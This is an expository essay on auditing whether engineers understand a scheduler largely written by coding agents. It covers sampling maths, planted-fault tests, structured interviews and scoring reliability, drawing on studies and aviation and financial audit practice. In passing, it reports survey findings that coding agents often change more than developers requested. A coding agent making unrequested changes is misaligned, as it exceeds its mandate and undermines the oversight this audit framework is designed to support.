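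An auditor can avoid the problem by counting the people who pass a test of the module instead of the people who wrote it. A single number for the whole system can still be misleading. If all 12 engineers understood the modules on their lists, the scheduler would have a seemingly healthy truck factor of six, since the six engineers with the most modules hold just over half of the 400. Yet one resignation would leave about 33 modules that nobody understands. The auditor should therefore set a minimum number of people for each module.

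Requiring two people to understand every module would be a lot of work, because each engineer would have to understand about 67 modules. It makes more sense to require two only where a failure would be serious. The second person also helps to pass on knowledge, since Naur thought that newcomers learn a program's theory by working closely with people who already have it. ONR accepts that an operator may depend on one person, whom it calls a "singleton", but expects a contingency plan for their absence and a formal handover when somebody else takes over the role.

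It may also make sense to judge the team as a whole, because colleagues who know whom to ask can fill each other's gaps. There are also questions no single engineer is responsible for, such as how a job moves through a dozen modules from submission to completion.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tests reactor operators both individually and as crews. In the licensing exam described by the NRC (1998), applicants must first pass a written test of fundamentals such as reactor theory. They then take a written exam on their own plant, covering its systems and emergency procedures. In the operating test, applicants individually walk through control room and plant tasks, and a crew responds to events together in a simulator. An auditor can likewise test each engineer alone on her own modules, and the team together on problems that cross modules.

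### Closed-book or open-book

The strictest closed-book test takes away the code, the documents and the AI tools. The main argument for it is that engineers sometimes have to act without them. Balepur and colleagues mention outages and confidential work as times when AI may be unavailable. If the company's coding agents run on the scheduler's cluster, a scheduler crash also takes away the tools that engineers would use to diagnose it. AI tools can also be available but wrong, and an engineer who doesn't understand the system herself will struggle to tell.

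Open-book results can also hide a lack of understanding. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) describes a study in which participants with only medium comprehension completed a task with AI that comparable participants without AI did not. Balepur and colleagues found something similar when students built a variant of tic-tac-toe, some with an agent that edited their code directly and others with a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets. The agent users were faster and more accurate, and the novices among them submitted code as accurate as the experts'.

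The students then answered 12 questions about their own code without seeing it, apart from any snippets in the questions. The agent users scored much lower than the chatbot users, and among the agent users, novices did worse than experts. An auditor who judged only work done with AI would have missed this difference in skill. But the students had under an hour with the code, and the model was GPT-4.1, so the gap may be much larger or smaller for engineers who maintain a system with current tools.

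The case for open-book testing is that engineers never work unaided, so a closed-book test measures something the job does not require. Even Naur's examples of people who understood a system used its code. Some of them, who had spent years installing and repairing a 200,000-line program that monitored factories, diagnosed faults almost entirely from their own knowledge and the annotated code, and could not think of any other documentation that would help. A test without the code would partly measure memory, as did some of Balepur and colleagues' questions, such as which functions existed in the students' code.

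AI help may also make little difference to how well people understand code. White, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, gave 20 students six Java snippets of about 30 to 70 lines. Each student read half of them with Google's Gemini available and half without, then answered four multiple-choice questions about each snippet. The average score was 3.22 out of 4 with AI and 3.23 without.

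The students could see the code during the quiz but could not use AI, so the experiment compared two ways of preparing for the same test. It does not show that engineers would do equally well on open-book and closed-book tests. The snippets were also easy, and students got full marks on about half of them, which left little room for AI to help. White and colleagues call the result an absence of evidence for a benefit, not evidence that there is none.

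They did find that students had a heavier mental workload with AI, which the students had not noticed. A small motor vibrated against each student's arm or shoulder every few seconds, and the student pressed a button in response. Slower responses indicate a heavier workload. Responses were 11.2% slower with AI overall, and still 6.9% slower during the quiz, when the students no longer had AI. The students' own ratings of their workload did not differ significantly.

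An auditor has no strong reason to ban engineers from using AI while they prepare, but how the engineers use it probably matters. About a quarter of the students in White and colleagues' study relied on the AI's explanations instead of reading the code. In Qiao and colleagues' Copilot study, students who actively checked the code understood it significantly better than those who passively accepted the answers.

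The auditor can set different test conditions for each level of understanding. Engineers should answer questions about purpose and failure modes from memory if they would have only minutes to act in a real outage. For questions about mechanism, they can use the code and documents but not AI, with a time limit short enough that someone new to the module could not work everything out on the spot. For safe modification, they can make a change with all their usual tools and then explain it without AI.

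It is also worth giving some engineers similar questions with and without AI. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* reports that Alakmeh and colleagues found no major difference in comprehension between the two conditions across 21 developers. But one group performed well only with AI, and engineers like that could look competent until the tools failed.

### The standard for the scheduler

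In the invented case, the auditor first asks the company which modules are critical. The company proposes the 15 that have caused incidents. The auditor then asks what damage each of the 400 modules could cause at worst, and adds 25 more. The company had listed one of these as minor because it only cleans up old files. But some of those files hold the saved progress of interrupted jobs, so a mistake by this module could destroy weeks of training.

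The auditor and the company then agree on this standard.

| Part of the scheduler | Levels required | Who must reach them | Help allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 critical modules, which can stop the cluster or destroy work | All four | Two engineers, tested separately | None for purpose and failure modes; code and documents for mechanism; everything for making a change, but no AI for explaining it |
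| 260 ordinary modules | Purpose, mechanism and failure modes | One engineer | Code and documents, no AI |
| 100 modules that are low-stakes or have a proof of a complete specification | Purpose, plus what any proof guarantees and assumes | One engineer | Code and documents, no AI |
| Five paths across modules, such as a job's route from submission through interruption to completion | Mechanism and failure modes | The on-call team together | None for the first 15 minutes, then everything |

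Engineers aren't required to show that they can safely modify the ordinary modules, because the company can undo a bad change to them within minutes. The company must name a second engineer for each critical module, which gives everyone three or four more modules to learn. The agreement must also set how many modules the auditor will examine and what score counts as a pass, both of which depend on how the tests are designed.

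Agents keep changing the code, so the auditor picks a date and asks the engineers about the version of the scheduler that was running then. Otherwise an engineer could fail for correctly describing Monday's code after an agent rewrote the module on Tuesday.

The auditor should not lower the standard for critical modules because agents rewrite them every week, even if the company objects that two engineers cannot keep up. The modules can still do just as much harm. The company can slow the rewrites, or move the dangerous part of each module into a smaller one that rarely changes. If it does neither, it should expect to fail the audit on those modules.

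## Reviewing a sample of the system in depth

An auditor cannot study all 400 scheduler modules closely, and the company's own engineers probably can't either. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agent-generated code, and half agreed that they sometimes approve agent code they do not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. These percentages are rough, because the respondents were volunteers reporting their own habits and the researchers discarded nearly two-thirds of the 583 submissions as incomplete, rushed or otherwise suspect. Still, few developers would falsely report approving code they don't understand.

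The auditor therefore reviews only a random sample of the modules in depth. This review comes before the other tests so that the auditor can check the engineers' answers against it. An auditor who interviewed the engineers first could not tell a correct answer from a confident wrong one, and might adopt the engineers' mistakes.

### Listing the modules and drawing at random

The auditor should first build a complete list of modules from the code running on the cluster on the audit date, then compare it with the company's register of responsible engineers. Sampling from the register alone would miss any unregistered modules, and those may well be ones that nobody understands.

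The list should include settings as well as code. Coding agents also run commands and change configurations, and developers may approve these actions with less care than they give to code. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, about half of the developers said they carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, but 61% of this group often let at least one kind of agent action through without looking at it closely. If an agent changed a time limit in a settings file on the cluster, the module that reads the file would behave differently even though its code had not changed.

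Next, the auditor groups the modules by risk. The scheduler's standard already divides them into 40 critical modules, 260 ordinary ones and 100 that are low-stakes or have a complete proof. The auditor samples a larger share of the critical modules and uses a random number generator to pick modules within each group. The choice is random because the company would offer the modules its engineers know best, and an auditor who picked the worst-looking ones would learn little about the rest. The auditor can add a few by hand, such as a module that agents rewrote 30 times last month, but should report those separately.

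The draw should also include at least two modules from every engineer. Suppose one engineer understands none of her 33 modules, which make up about 8% of the scheduler. A plain random draw of 29 modules would miss all of them about one time in 13.

### How many modules to draw

Suppose the engineers do not understand 40 of the 400 modules, or 10%. Each random draw then has a 90% chance of landing on a module they do understand, and the chance that n draws all do so is 0.9ⁿ. That chance is 5.2% for 28 draws and 4.7% for 29, so the auditor must draw 29 modules to have at least a 95% chance of finding one that the engineers do not understand.

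This assumes that the review always exposes a gap when it meets one. In practice, an engineer may guess well, or the auditor may happen to ask about the part of the module she knows. If the review catches only 70% of gaps, each draw has a 7% chance of exposing one (10% × 70%), and the auditor needs 42 modules. The general formula is:

n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p × s)

Here n is the number of modules to draw, rounded up, and ln is the natural logarithm. The auditor chooses c, the wanted chance of exposing at least one gap. The share of modules that the engineers do not understand is p, and the share of gaps that the review catches is s. For a 95% chance, the formula gives these sample sizes:

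| Modules not understood | Draws if the review catches every gap | Draws if it catches 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (80 of 400) | 14 | 20 |
| 10% (40 of 400) | 29 | 42 |
| 5% (20 of 400) | 59 | 85 |

The formula does not include the size of the system. If the engineers of a 4,000-module scheduler did not understand 10% of its modules, the auditor would still need about 29 draws.

The formula slightly overstates the number of draws because it assumes the auditor could pick the same module twice. Without repeats, the exact answer for the first example is 28. The difference is larger when gaps are rare. If the engineers fail to understand only four of the 400 modules, the formula gives 299 draws and the exact answer is 211. Even then, the auditor would have to review more than half of the scheduler to be fairly sure of finding one of the four.

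The 70% catch rate is an assumption. An auditor can roughly estimate the real rate by running the same review on people who almost certainly do not understand the module, such as competent engineers who have never worked on it. If three out of ten pass, the review catches about 70% of gaps, though ten people give only a loose estimate.

In the invented case, the auditor draws 42 modules, of which 20 are critical, 18 ordinary and four low-stakes. Because the auditor samples the groups at different rates, the chance of exposing a gap depends on which groups the gaps are in. If the 40 modules that the engineers do not understand include the same share of each group, the chance of exposing at least one is about 97%. If all 40 are ordinary, it is about 88%. The auditor accepts the lower figure because gaps in ordinary modules do less harm.

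### What a clean sample shows

If the review finds no gaps in the 42 modules, the auditor can say that this result would have been unlikely if the engineers had failed to understand 40 modules spread across the three groups. That does not mean there is a 95% chance that the engineers understand nearly everything, because that chance also depends on how likely it was before the review. An auditor who knows that agents wrote most of the code and that nobody reads it closely should start out doubtful.

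A clean sample can also miss a few important gaps. Suppose the engineers do not understand four of the 40 critical modules, and each review has a 70% chance of catching a gap in the module it covers. Reviewing 20 modules will then expose none of the four gaps about 17% of the time. The auditor would have to review 30 modules to lower that chance to 5%. Because a fault in a critical module can stop the cluster or destroy weeks of training, the extra ten reviews may be worth the time.

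The result covers individual modules as they were on the audit date. It does not cover the five paths that cross several modules, but these are few enough for the auditor to reconstruct them all.

### Following a requirement through aircraft software

Aviation regulators have long reviewed software by sampling, because they can't test it exhaustively. *Study on Technical Focuses and Sampling Coverage Strategy of Airborne Software Reviews* (Sun, Edwards and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate of 14 million lines of code for the Boeing 787.

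The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves the software used on aircraft. Its *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018), an order to FAA certification staff, describes sampling as the main way to assess whether software complies with the aviation standard DO-178. Its first example is tracing a requirement for the whole system to the requirements for its software, then to the design, the source code, the machine instructions generated from that code, the tests and the test results.

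An auditor can do the same with the scheduler. Suppose the company requires that an interrupted job lose no more than an hour of work. According to the design description, the module that interrupts jobs saves a job's progress before it takes the machines away. In the code, the auditor finds that the module requests a save from the storage system, waits 30 seconds and then takes the machines whether or not the save has finished. The only test of this step passes, but it uses a storage system that replies at once. If storage is slow, the job has to restart from its previous save, which may be several hours old. This problem doesn't appear in any document on file, so it is a good one to ask the engineer about.

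Sun and colleagues recommend following these threads in both directions. Working upwards, a reviewer picks a piece of code and looks for the requirement behind it. This can expose behaviour that nobody asked for, a common problem with agents. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 51% of developers said they had stepped in because an agent changed more than they had requested. The auditor might find a few lines that cancel any job after its fifth interruption. If no requirement mentions this, the auditor can ask whether the responsible engineer knows about it.

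The FAA adjusts its scrutiny to the risk, considering how much harm a software failure could cause, how large, complex and novel the software is, and how much experience the developer has with the standard. According to Sun and colleagues, the current version of DO-178 requires software to meet 71 objectives if its failure could be catastrophic and 26 if its failure would have only minor effects.

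Aircraft software reviews differ from a comprehension audit in two ways. Aircraft developers must keep records that connect each requirement to its code and tests, but the scheduler company may never have written down what it wanted from a module. If so, the auditor has to ask what the module is for and record that its purpose was undocumented. FAA staff also assess whether the software and its records comply, rather than whether a particular engineer can explain them. They do talk to the engineers, though. In a 2011 version of the order, since replaced, the FAA told reviewers to request that the responsible managers and developers be available to answer questions.

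The FAA defines a sample as a "representative set", which leaves room for the reviewer's judgement. Experienced reviewers may well find more problems by choosing the sample themselves than by drawing it at random, but they cannot calculate the chance that they missed something. Sun and colleagues warn that reviewers with different backgrounds may reach different conclusions. To check for this, two auditors can independently reconstruct the same three or four modules and compare their results.

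### Rebuilding a module and comparing accounts

To reconstruct a module, the auditor works on a copy of the scheduler that isn't connected to the real cluster. The auditor reads the code before the agent's design description, because someone who reads the description first tends to see the described design in the code.

The auditor then writes an account that covers the four levels of understanding in the standard, or fewer for modules with a lower requirement. For purpose, the auditor lists what uses the module and what it relies on. For mechanism, the auditor follows an ordinary case step by step. For failure modes, the auditor works out what should happen in a particular failure and then causes it, for example by disconnecting the storage system or submitting two urgent jobs at the same moment. For safe modification, the auditor makes a small change and finds out what else it affects.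 The auditor reads the company's documents only after finishing the account, and notes where they differ from it.

The auditor can use AI to read the code faster, but the AI may make the same mistake as the agent that wrote the module. The auditor should therefore add an AI's explanation to the answer key only after confirming it by reading the relevant code or running the case.

Next, the responsible engineer explains the module, using only the help the standard allows. The auditor writes the questions in advance from the answer key to make the engineers' accounts comparable. In the invented case, two engineers explain each critical module, so the 42 modules yield 62 accounts, or about five per engineer.

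The auditor compares the two accounts claim by claim. Suppose the engineer says that the module always finishes saving a job before it takes the machines. The auditor disconnects storage in the test copy and submits an urgent job. After 30 seconds the module takes the machines, and the interrupted job restarts from a save that is four hours old. The engineer was wrong about a critical module. If the module had waited for the save instead, the test would have shown that the auditor had misread the code and needed to correct the answer key.

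The company should be able to challenge the comparison. The 2011 version of the FAA's order let developers respond to a review and noted that they might need several days. It also required reviewers to list each item they examined, with its version and date, and to explain how they reached each finding so that others could reconstruct it later. A comprehension audit needs such records even more, because agents may have rewritten the module by the time anyone disputes the result.

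If the engineer had said at once that slow storage could make a job lose four hours of work, the auditor would have told the company about the problem but would not have recorded a gap in the engineer's understanding.

### Planting faults in a copy

The auditor can also test the people responsible for a module by placing errors in a separate copy of the code and asking them to find the errors. This fault-finding test is easy to mark because the auditor chose the errors, but the auditor must know the module well enough to choose errors that matter.

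*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* reports the most relevant experiment so far. Its 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional developers. The experiment used three small Java programming tasks, each requiring a single method, or block of code: removing the last line break from a piece of text, converting percentages to grades, and calculating invoices. Each participant wrote one method by hand, wrote another with help from an AI chat tool, and read only the description of the third task.

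The researchers told participants that the study was about code quality and efficiency, to keep them from studying the code unusually hard. They checked that each participant's code passed a set of tests. An experimenter then planted four errors in each piece of that code, and five in a ready-made solution to the task that the participant had only read about. The errors included off-by-one numbers, reversed conditions and swapped arithmetic signs. The altered code still compiled, so participants had to find the errors by reading, without any tools.

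| Code | Planted errors found | Average time on the search | Errors marked from memory of the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s | 59.3% of those found |
| Written with AI | 80% | 2 min 33 s | 34.3% of those found |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s | Not applicable |

After adjusting for differences between tasks and participants, the researchers estimated that people needed 32.5 seconds per error in code they had written by hand, 41.6 seconds in code they had written with AI and 87.2 seconds in unseen code. The evidence for a difference was strong between AI-assisted and unseen code (p < 0.001) but much weaker between handwritten and AI-assisted code (p = 0.043).

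People who used AI therefore still got much of the understanding they would have got from writing the code, at least for these small tasks. Using AI also cut the average programming time from 24 minutes 41 seconds to 14 minutes 31 seconds, which saved far more time than the extra half minute they spent looking for errors. But they missed more errors, and in a real system those could take much more than half a minute to deal with. Ten participants said they had checked the generated code only superficially, and one described the check as "tests pass, zap, done".

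Participants also took longer to find each error if more of their final code came directly from the AI, or if they pasted more of the task description into their prompts. They took about 20% less time per error for each extra point they gave their own understanding of the code on a five-point scale. However, 18 of the 33 participants with usable ratings rated both pieces of code the same.

### What a fault-finding score means

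People who had never seen the code found two-thirds of the planted errors, so an auditor cannot treat a score of 70% as evidence that an engineer understands her module. The auditor needs an outsider baseline, the score that a competent engineer who has never seen the system gets on the same test. The outsiders should be about as skilled as the company's engineers, because participants who rated themselves as better programmers found errors considerably faster.

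A test with four errors is also too short to judge one person. If people found errors at the rates in the experiment, and each error were equally hard to find, an outsider would find all four about 20% of the time and someone who had written the code with AI about 41% of the time. A perfect score would therefore do little to distinguish the two.

Testing the whole team gives a somewhat clearer result. Suppose the auditor plants four errors in each of six critical modules and has each of the 12 engineers search one module, which gives 48 chances to find an error. At the experiment's rates, engineers who had written the code with AI would find about 38, and outsiders about 32. Chance alone would often move either total by three or more, so even a team result could be ambiguous. The auditor should also record how long people take, because the groups in the experiment differed more in time than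 in errors found.

The difference might be greater in a real module. The participants could read a whole method in a couple of minutes, but in a module of several thousand lines, an outsider would not know where to begin, while an engineer who understood it would. Some participants also expected the difference in understanding to grow with the size of the task. But participants searched code they had written earlier in the same session, whereas an engineer may have approved her module a year ago. The experiment also used a small model in a chat window, and today's agents write far more code with far less human involvement, which could leave engineers' understanding closer to that of outsiders.

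The type of error matters too. A careful reader can notice a reversed condition without knowing what the code is for. The experiment may also have partly measured memory, since participants said they recognised many of the errors because they remembered the original. For the scheduler, the auditor should plant errors that look reasonable on the page but break something the company cares about. For example, the altered module could save a job's progress to the right place but under the name of the job replacing it. To notice this, an engineer has to know how the scheduler finds a saved job when it restarts.

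Each planted error must change what the module does, and the auditor should run the module to confirm this. The engineers should know that there are errors but not how many. The experimenters used five errors in the unseen code and four elsewhere so that participants could not rely on a fixed number. The engineers must work without AI or the module's change history, since comparing the altered copy with the original would reveal every error. The auditor must also count how often engineers flag correct code, because otherwise an engineer could get full marks by flagging every line. The auditor should keep the copy on machines that cannot reach the real cluster and delete it afterwards, because a planted error that reached the live scheduler could destroy real work.

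### Trained models

Sampling works less well for trained models. An auditor can still list and sample the software that people built around a model, such as the training code, the filters that select its data and the tests of the finished model. If the developers decided to remove medical records from the training data, for example, the auditor can check whether the filter's code implements that decision, then check a sample of the data that passed through it.

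The model's behaviour comes from a huge number of learned values that nobody wrote by hand. Auditors can run the model many times on a particular case and see what it does, but they cannot list all the cases as they can list the 400 modules. They therefore cannot use the sampling formula to work out how much of the model's behaviour its developers might misunderstand.

Auditors could still plant faults in the training process. For example, they could turn off the filter for one of 20 data sources, train a small model on the result and ask the developers to work out what had changed. Having made the change themselves, the auditors could check the answer. But each fault would need its own training run, and a fault that is obvious in a small model may be hard to see in a large one, or the other way round.

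### What the reviews cost

If each reconstruction takes two days on average, the 42 scheduler modules will take 84 working days. Four auditors could finish in a little over four weeks, plus the time for the five paths across modules. The low-stakes modules should take much less than two days each, because the auditor only needs to establish what they are for and what any proof guarantees. The critical modules will probably take more.

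The auditor can sometimes stop early. If the first ten critical modules include four that their engineers cannot explain, the auditor has already found gaps in understanding, and further reviews would mainly show how widespread they are.

A company that can do only 15 reviews gets much weaker evidence. If the auditor draws 15 modules with equal chances and the review catches 70% of gaps, finding none would be surprising only if the engineers did not understand at least about 26% of the scheduler, or 104 modules.

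## Interviewing the people responsible

The sampled deep reviews give the auditor an answer key for 42 scheduler modules. The auditor then uses structured interviews to collect the engineers' 62 explanations and compares them with the key. In an unstructured conversation, the auditor would press some engineers harder than others, and could not tell afterwards whether a better score came from better understanding or easier questions.

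### The financial auditor's walkthrough

The walkthrough, in which a financial auditor follows a single transaction through a company, is a useful model for these interviews. According to the PCAOB, the auditor uses the same documents and software as the staff. "Probing questions" that go beyond that transaction help the auditor learn what other kinds of transaction the process handles and notice where a necessary control is missing.

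A job is the scheduler's equivalent of a transaction. For each sampled module, the auditor can use the logs to find a real job that the module handled, such as a training run that lost its machines at 2:10 pm on a Tuesday and resumed that evening. The engineer explains what the module did to that job. The auditor then asks what would have happened if the job had been ten times larger, or if a second urgent job had arrived a minute later.

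Asking questions does not provide sufficient evidence by itself, so a walkthrough usually combines it with the other audit procedures. In the scheduler interviews, the auditor likewise checks answers against the logs and the test copy. The PCAOB also tells auditors to vary their tests from year to year to make them less predictable, so a comprehension auditor should pick new jobs and write new questions for each audit.

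In a walkthrough, the auditor asks questions mainly to understand a process, so if a clerk can't answer one, the auditor can ask the clerk's colleague. In a comprehension audit, the clerk's failure to answer would itself be a finding.

### Whom to call and for how long

The auditor chooses whom to interview, because the company would send the people who explain things best. The sample includes modules from all 12 engineers, so the auditor interviews each of them alone. A manager in the room might answer for an engineer or make her reluctant to admit what she doesn't know. If the schedule allows, the auditor interviews the two engineers for a critical module back to back, so that they cannot compare questions.

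Suppose the auditor allows 25 minutes for each explanation of a critical module, 15 for an ordinary one and five for a low-stakes one. The engineers responsible for critical modules also make a small change in the test copy overnight and spend ten minutes explaining it the next day. The auditor hands out these exercises after the first interview, because handing them out earlier would reveal which modules are in the sample. The interviews would take about 28 hours in total, or less than two and a half hours per engineer.

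The auditor should move on from each question after about three minutes, to leave time for the others. *Explain Your Code* (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026) describes an AI system that examined 247 students on programs they had submitted for a university course. Students had 16 minutes to type answers to three questions. Time ran out in 47 of 461 examinations, mostly because students had spent too long on the first two questions. Speaking is faster than typing, but an interview can run out of time in the same way.

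### Eight questions for one module

The interview starts with questions that engineers must answer from memory, because they could read some of the answers off the code. *Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* (2026) includes a similar protocol for an introductory programming course. The teaching assistant keeps the code hidden while the student explains the problem and describes the solution in plain English, then asks about the code itself.

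These are the questions for the module that interrupts jobs:

| Help allowed | Level | Question |
|---|---|---|
| None | Purpose | If this module stopped running, who would notice first, and what would they see? |
| None | Failure modes | An urgent job arrives while storage is slow. Can the interrupted job lose more than an hour of work? Say yes or no, then explain. |
| None | Failure modes | A user complains that her job has gone back four hours. What do you check first, and what would rule this module out? |
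| None | Failure modes | Which important case has nobody tested? |
| Code and documents | Mechanism | This job lost its machines at 2:10 pm on Tuesday. Where in the code did each step happen? |
| Code and documents | Mechanism | What would change if the module waited five seconds instead of 30? |
| Code and documents | Mechanism | Why does it wait 30 seconds, and would you keep that? |
| All tools for the change, no AI for the explanation | Safe modification | You changed the module yesterday so that it waits for the save to finish. What else does that affect, and how would you undo it? |

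The order within each group also matters. The question about the user's complaint reveals that a job can lose hours of work, so it must come after the question about slow storage. Other modules get questions of the same form, with details from their own answer keys, and modules with a lower requirement get fewer questions.

A strong answer to the slow-storage question would be "Yes. It requests a save, waits 30 seconds, then takes the machines anyway. The job goes back to its previous save, which could be hours old." A weak answer would be "No. The module coordinates with storage to preserve state, so interrupted jobs resume with minimal disruption." The weak answer sounds more professional, and an auditor without an answer key might well prefer it.

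If the auditor asks why the module waits 30 seconds, a strong answer might be, "As far as I can tell, nobody chose it. The agent put it in and I didn't question it. Most saves take ten seconds, but the biggest jobs need two minutes, so I'd make it longer for those." The auditor can check those times in the logs. A weak answer would be one that could apply to any time limit, such as "Thirty seconds is a standard limit that balances responsiveness and reliability."

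### Exposing borrowed answers

An engineer may have memorised the agent's description of the module or be getting answers from a hidden AI tool during the interview. Some rules of questioning make these borrowed answers easier to spot. *Designing an AI Agent That Does Not Tutor* (Cho, 2026) presents a set of such rules for an AI agent that questions physics students without teaching them.

The student must commit to a prediction before explaining it. Otherwise the student can list several possibilities without claiming any of them, and the agent has nothing to test. If an answer looks pasted or sounds like a textbook, the agent asks the student to restate it without technical terms, and makes no accusation.

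The agent then quotes the student's own words back and changes one detail. Suppose an engineer has correctly said that a job can lose hours of work when storage is slow. The auditor might ask: "You said it 'takes the machines anyway'. Suppose storage is fast, but the job is enormous. Does anything change?" An engineer who understands the module will see that a very large save can also take more than 30 seconds. One who has memorised a sentence about slow storage may say that the job is now safe. The auditor should change only one detail so that it is clear what caused a different answer.

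The auditor follows up on correct answers as well as wrong ones, because otherwise the engineer could infer from each follow-up that she had made a mistake. Cho also tries to keep the agent's replies from revealing whether an answer was right. Cho allows at most two follow-ups per question, plus one if the student's claims conflict.

Cho tested these rules in more than 40 scripted conversations with simulated students. One simulated student pasted in answers from a textbook or chatbot. This student scored four out of six, plus a bonus point, before the agent began to confront students with cases that contradicted their answers. Afterwards it scored zero or one in four of six runs and three in the other two. But no real student has used the agent, and Cho wrote both the simulated students and the scoring rules. A real person might abandon a correct answer just because someone questioned it,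 so the auditor should tell the engineers beforehand that every answer gets a follow-up.

Interviewers can also give answers away. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (Challen and Zilles, 2026) used one AI to talk to students and a hidden one to grade them and guide the conversation, so that the first never saw the marking scheme and could not leak it. Even so, in a test with a simulated student who gave one fact per question, the hidden AI included terms from the reference answer in its guidance, and the student got the top grade. Two human auditors could divide the work in the same way. One asks the prepared questions without having seen the answer key. The other, who reconstructed the module, listens and indicates which prepared follow-up to use.

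*Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (Ipeirotis and Rizakos, 2026) describes spoken final exams that an AI examiner gave to 73 business students at New York University. In the first term, 31% of the examiner's question turns contained two or more questions, and it reworded questions when students asked it to repeat them. An auditor should avoid both mistakes by asking one question at a time and repeating it word for word when asked.

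### A written scale and two scorers

The auditor fixes the scoring scale before the first interview. This one adapts ideas from both Sarne and colleagues and Challen and Zilles:

| Score | The answer |
|---|---|
| 4 | Agrees with the answer key and gives the reason or the consequence, after no more than general prompts such as "go on" |
| 3 | Agrees with the answer key, but leaves out the reason or the consequence |
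| 2 | Agrees with the answer key only after a specific question supplied part of the answer |
| 1 | Admits not knowing, and gives a sensible account of where to look |
| 0 | Contradicts the answer key, or is so general that it would fit any module |

An admission of ignorance scores higher than a confident mistake because an engineer who knows she doesn't understand something will check before she acts. Forgetting the name of a function doesn't lower the score. The auditor should also interview a few competent outsiders and set the passing score above what they can reach by reading the code during the interview.

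Two people score every interview separately, write down the words that justify each score, and record their scores before comparing them. They also need a shared rule for combining the scores from one interview. When Challen and Zilles each graded the same ten transcripts, they gave the same grade to six and were within one level on nine. On the remaining transcript, one gave the highest of four grades and the other gave the third-highest, partly because one had averaged the parts of the exam and the other had gone by the weakest part. With a common rule, their disagreement fell by half. For the scheduler, the scorers can average an engineer's scores within each level of understanding, but the engineer has to pass every required level.

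### How reliable oral examinations are

Examiners often disagree. Challen and Zilles cite a study in which 28 people who graded programming work with a shared marking scheme showed almost no agreement. In another study, of a British clinical exam for doctors, examiner strictness alone changed about one in 25 pass-or-fail results.

Structure and training help examiners agree. *Structured approaches to improving outcomes of oral exam* (Torab-Miandoab, Ghafourifard and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 102 studies of oral exams in medicine and related fields. Agreement between examiners ranged from 0.47 to 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement, and training or standardisation raised it from 0.49 to 0.82. Exams needed about six to ten cases or examiners to reach a reliability of 0.80, a common threshold for a good test. Half of the studies were small, and nearly all had limited relevance beyond their own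 setting.

Exams need that many cases partly because a good performance on one says little about the next. Sarne and colleagues examined 212 students on two different programs, and the correlation between their scores was only 0.31. It was 0.34 in another course, where staff gave each student two five-minute oral exams. Some of the students may really have understood one program better than the other, so these figures do not isolate the error in the exam. But if an interview about one module has a reliability of 0.31, the standard formula for the average of n such interviews is:

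reliability = 0.31n / (1 + 0.31(n − 1))

This gives 0.69 for five modules and 0.80 for nine. Each of the scheduler's engineers explains about five modules, which is too few to judge firmly how well she understands her whole list. Each score is still evidence about the module it covers, and the 62 explanations together give much stronger evidence about the team than five give about one engineer.

### Interviews that AI runs or grades

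AI examiners could make longer exams affordable. Scale was the most consistent objection to oral exams among the teachers in *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (2026), a report on a workshop about assessment in computing. The system that Sarne and colleagues describe cost at most $1.37 in AI fees per examination. It also seems to have measured something that automated tests missed. On one exercise, more than 99% of the students' programs scored at least 90 out of 100 on the tests, but the same students' scores for explaining their programs ranged from 15 to 93. Explanation scores correlated at 0.42 with students' average grades on the final exercise, and had almost no correlation with code quality. Nobody compared the AI's scores with those of human examiners.

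The AI grader was very consistent, with an agreement of 0.978 when Sarne and colleagues had it grade 50 transcripts five more times each. But a consistent grader can still be wrong. A separate AI that graded the code had an agreement of 0.999, yet on one exercise it wrongly took points off 148 of 216 students for a fault in a file the course staff had supplied.

Graders can also come to agree by discussing their scores. Ipeirotis and Rizakos had three AI models from different companies score each exam on five criteria. All three gave the same score 29% of the time in the first term and 49% in the second. After the models read each other's reasoning and revised their scores, they agreed 74% and 86% of the time. The models cited evidence from the transcripts for their changes, but Ipeirotis and Rizakos could not rule out that the models were drifting towards each other's scores. Human graders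 can drift in the same way, so an audit should report how often they agreed before the discussion.

AI grading during the conversation was less dependable. In the course taught by Challen, the hidden AI graded students as they talked. A different AI later graded the transcripts without seeing those grades, and gave the same grade in only 35% of 40 cases. The live grader gave the top grade 20 times, and the later one gave it twice. When the original model graded the transcripts, its results were much closer to the later grader's, so the difference came mainly from the live method. In live grading, students got credit for points that the interviewer had drawn out of them. The class had 11 students and nothing was at stake, but the result is still a good reason for the auditor's scorers to work from the complete recording or transcript.

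For 12 engineers, an AI interviewer would save little time, because reconstructing the modules takes far longer than the interviews. AI is more useful as an extra scorer of the transcripts. It can flag answers where its score is far from both human scores, and the human scorers then review those answers and decide the final scores.

### A prepared talk instead of questions

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires a 20- to 30-minute video of a prepared talk with each paper submitted for 2027, instead of live questions. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding them, and people who do so probably could not explain their results or answer questions about them.

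STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require at least one human author to present the work on camera, though authors may use AI to prepare the slides and organise the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper because the talk is poor, without considering the paper's technical merits. The paper is still the main thing under review, according to STOC's *Call for Papers*. The organisers describe the rules as experiments, and authors will not learn the decisions until February 2027.

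A poor recorded talk can be quite strong evidence that the speaker lacks understanding. Some people are just bad at recording themselves, but an author who has had two weeks to prepare and still cannot say what made the problem hard probably does not understand the proof. A good talk is weaker evidence of understanding, because the speaker chooses what to cover, can record it many times and may be reading a script that an AI wrote. Nobody can interrupt to ask what happens if one assumption fails. If only one author appears, the video gives no evidence about what the others understand.

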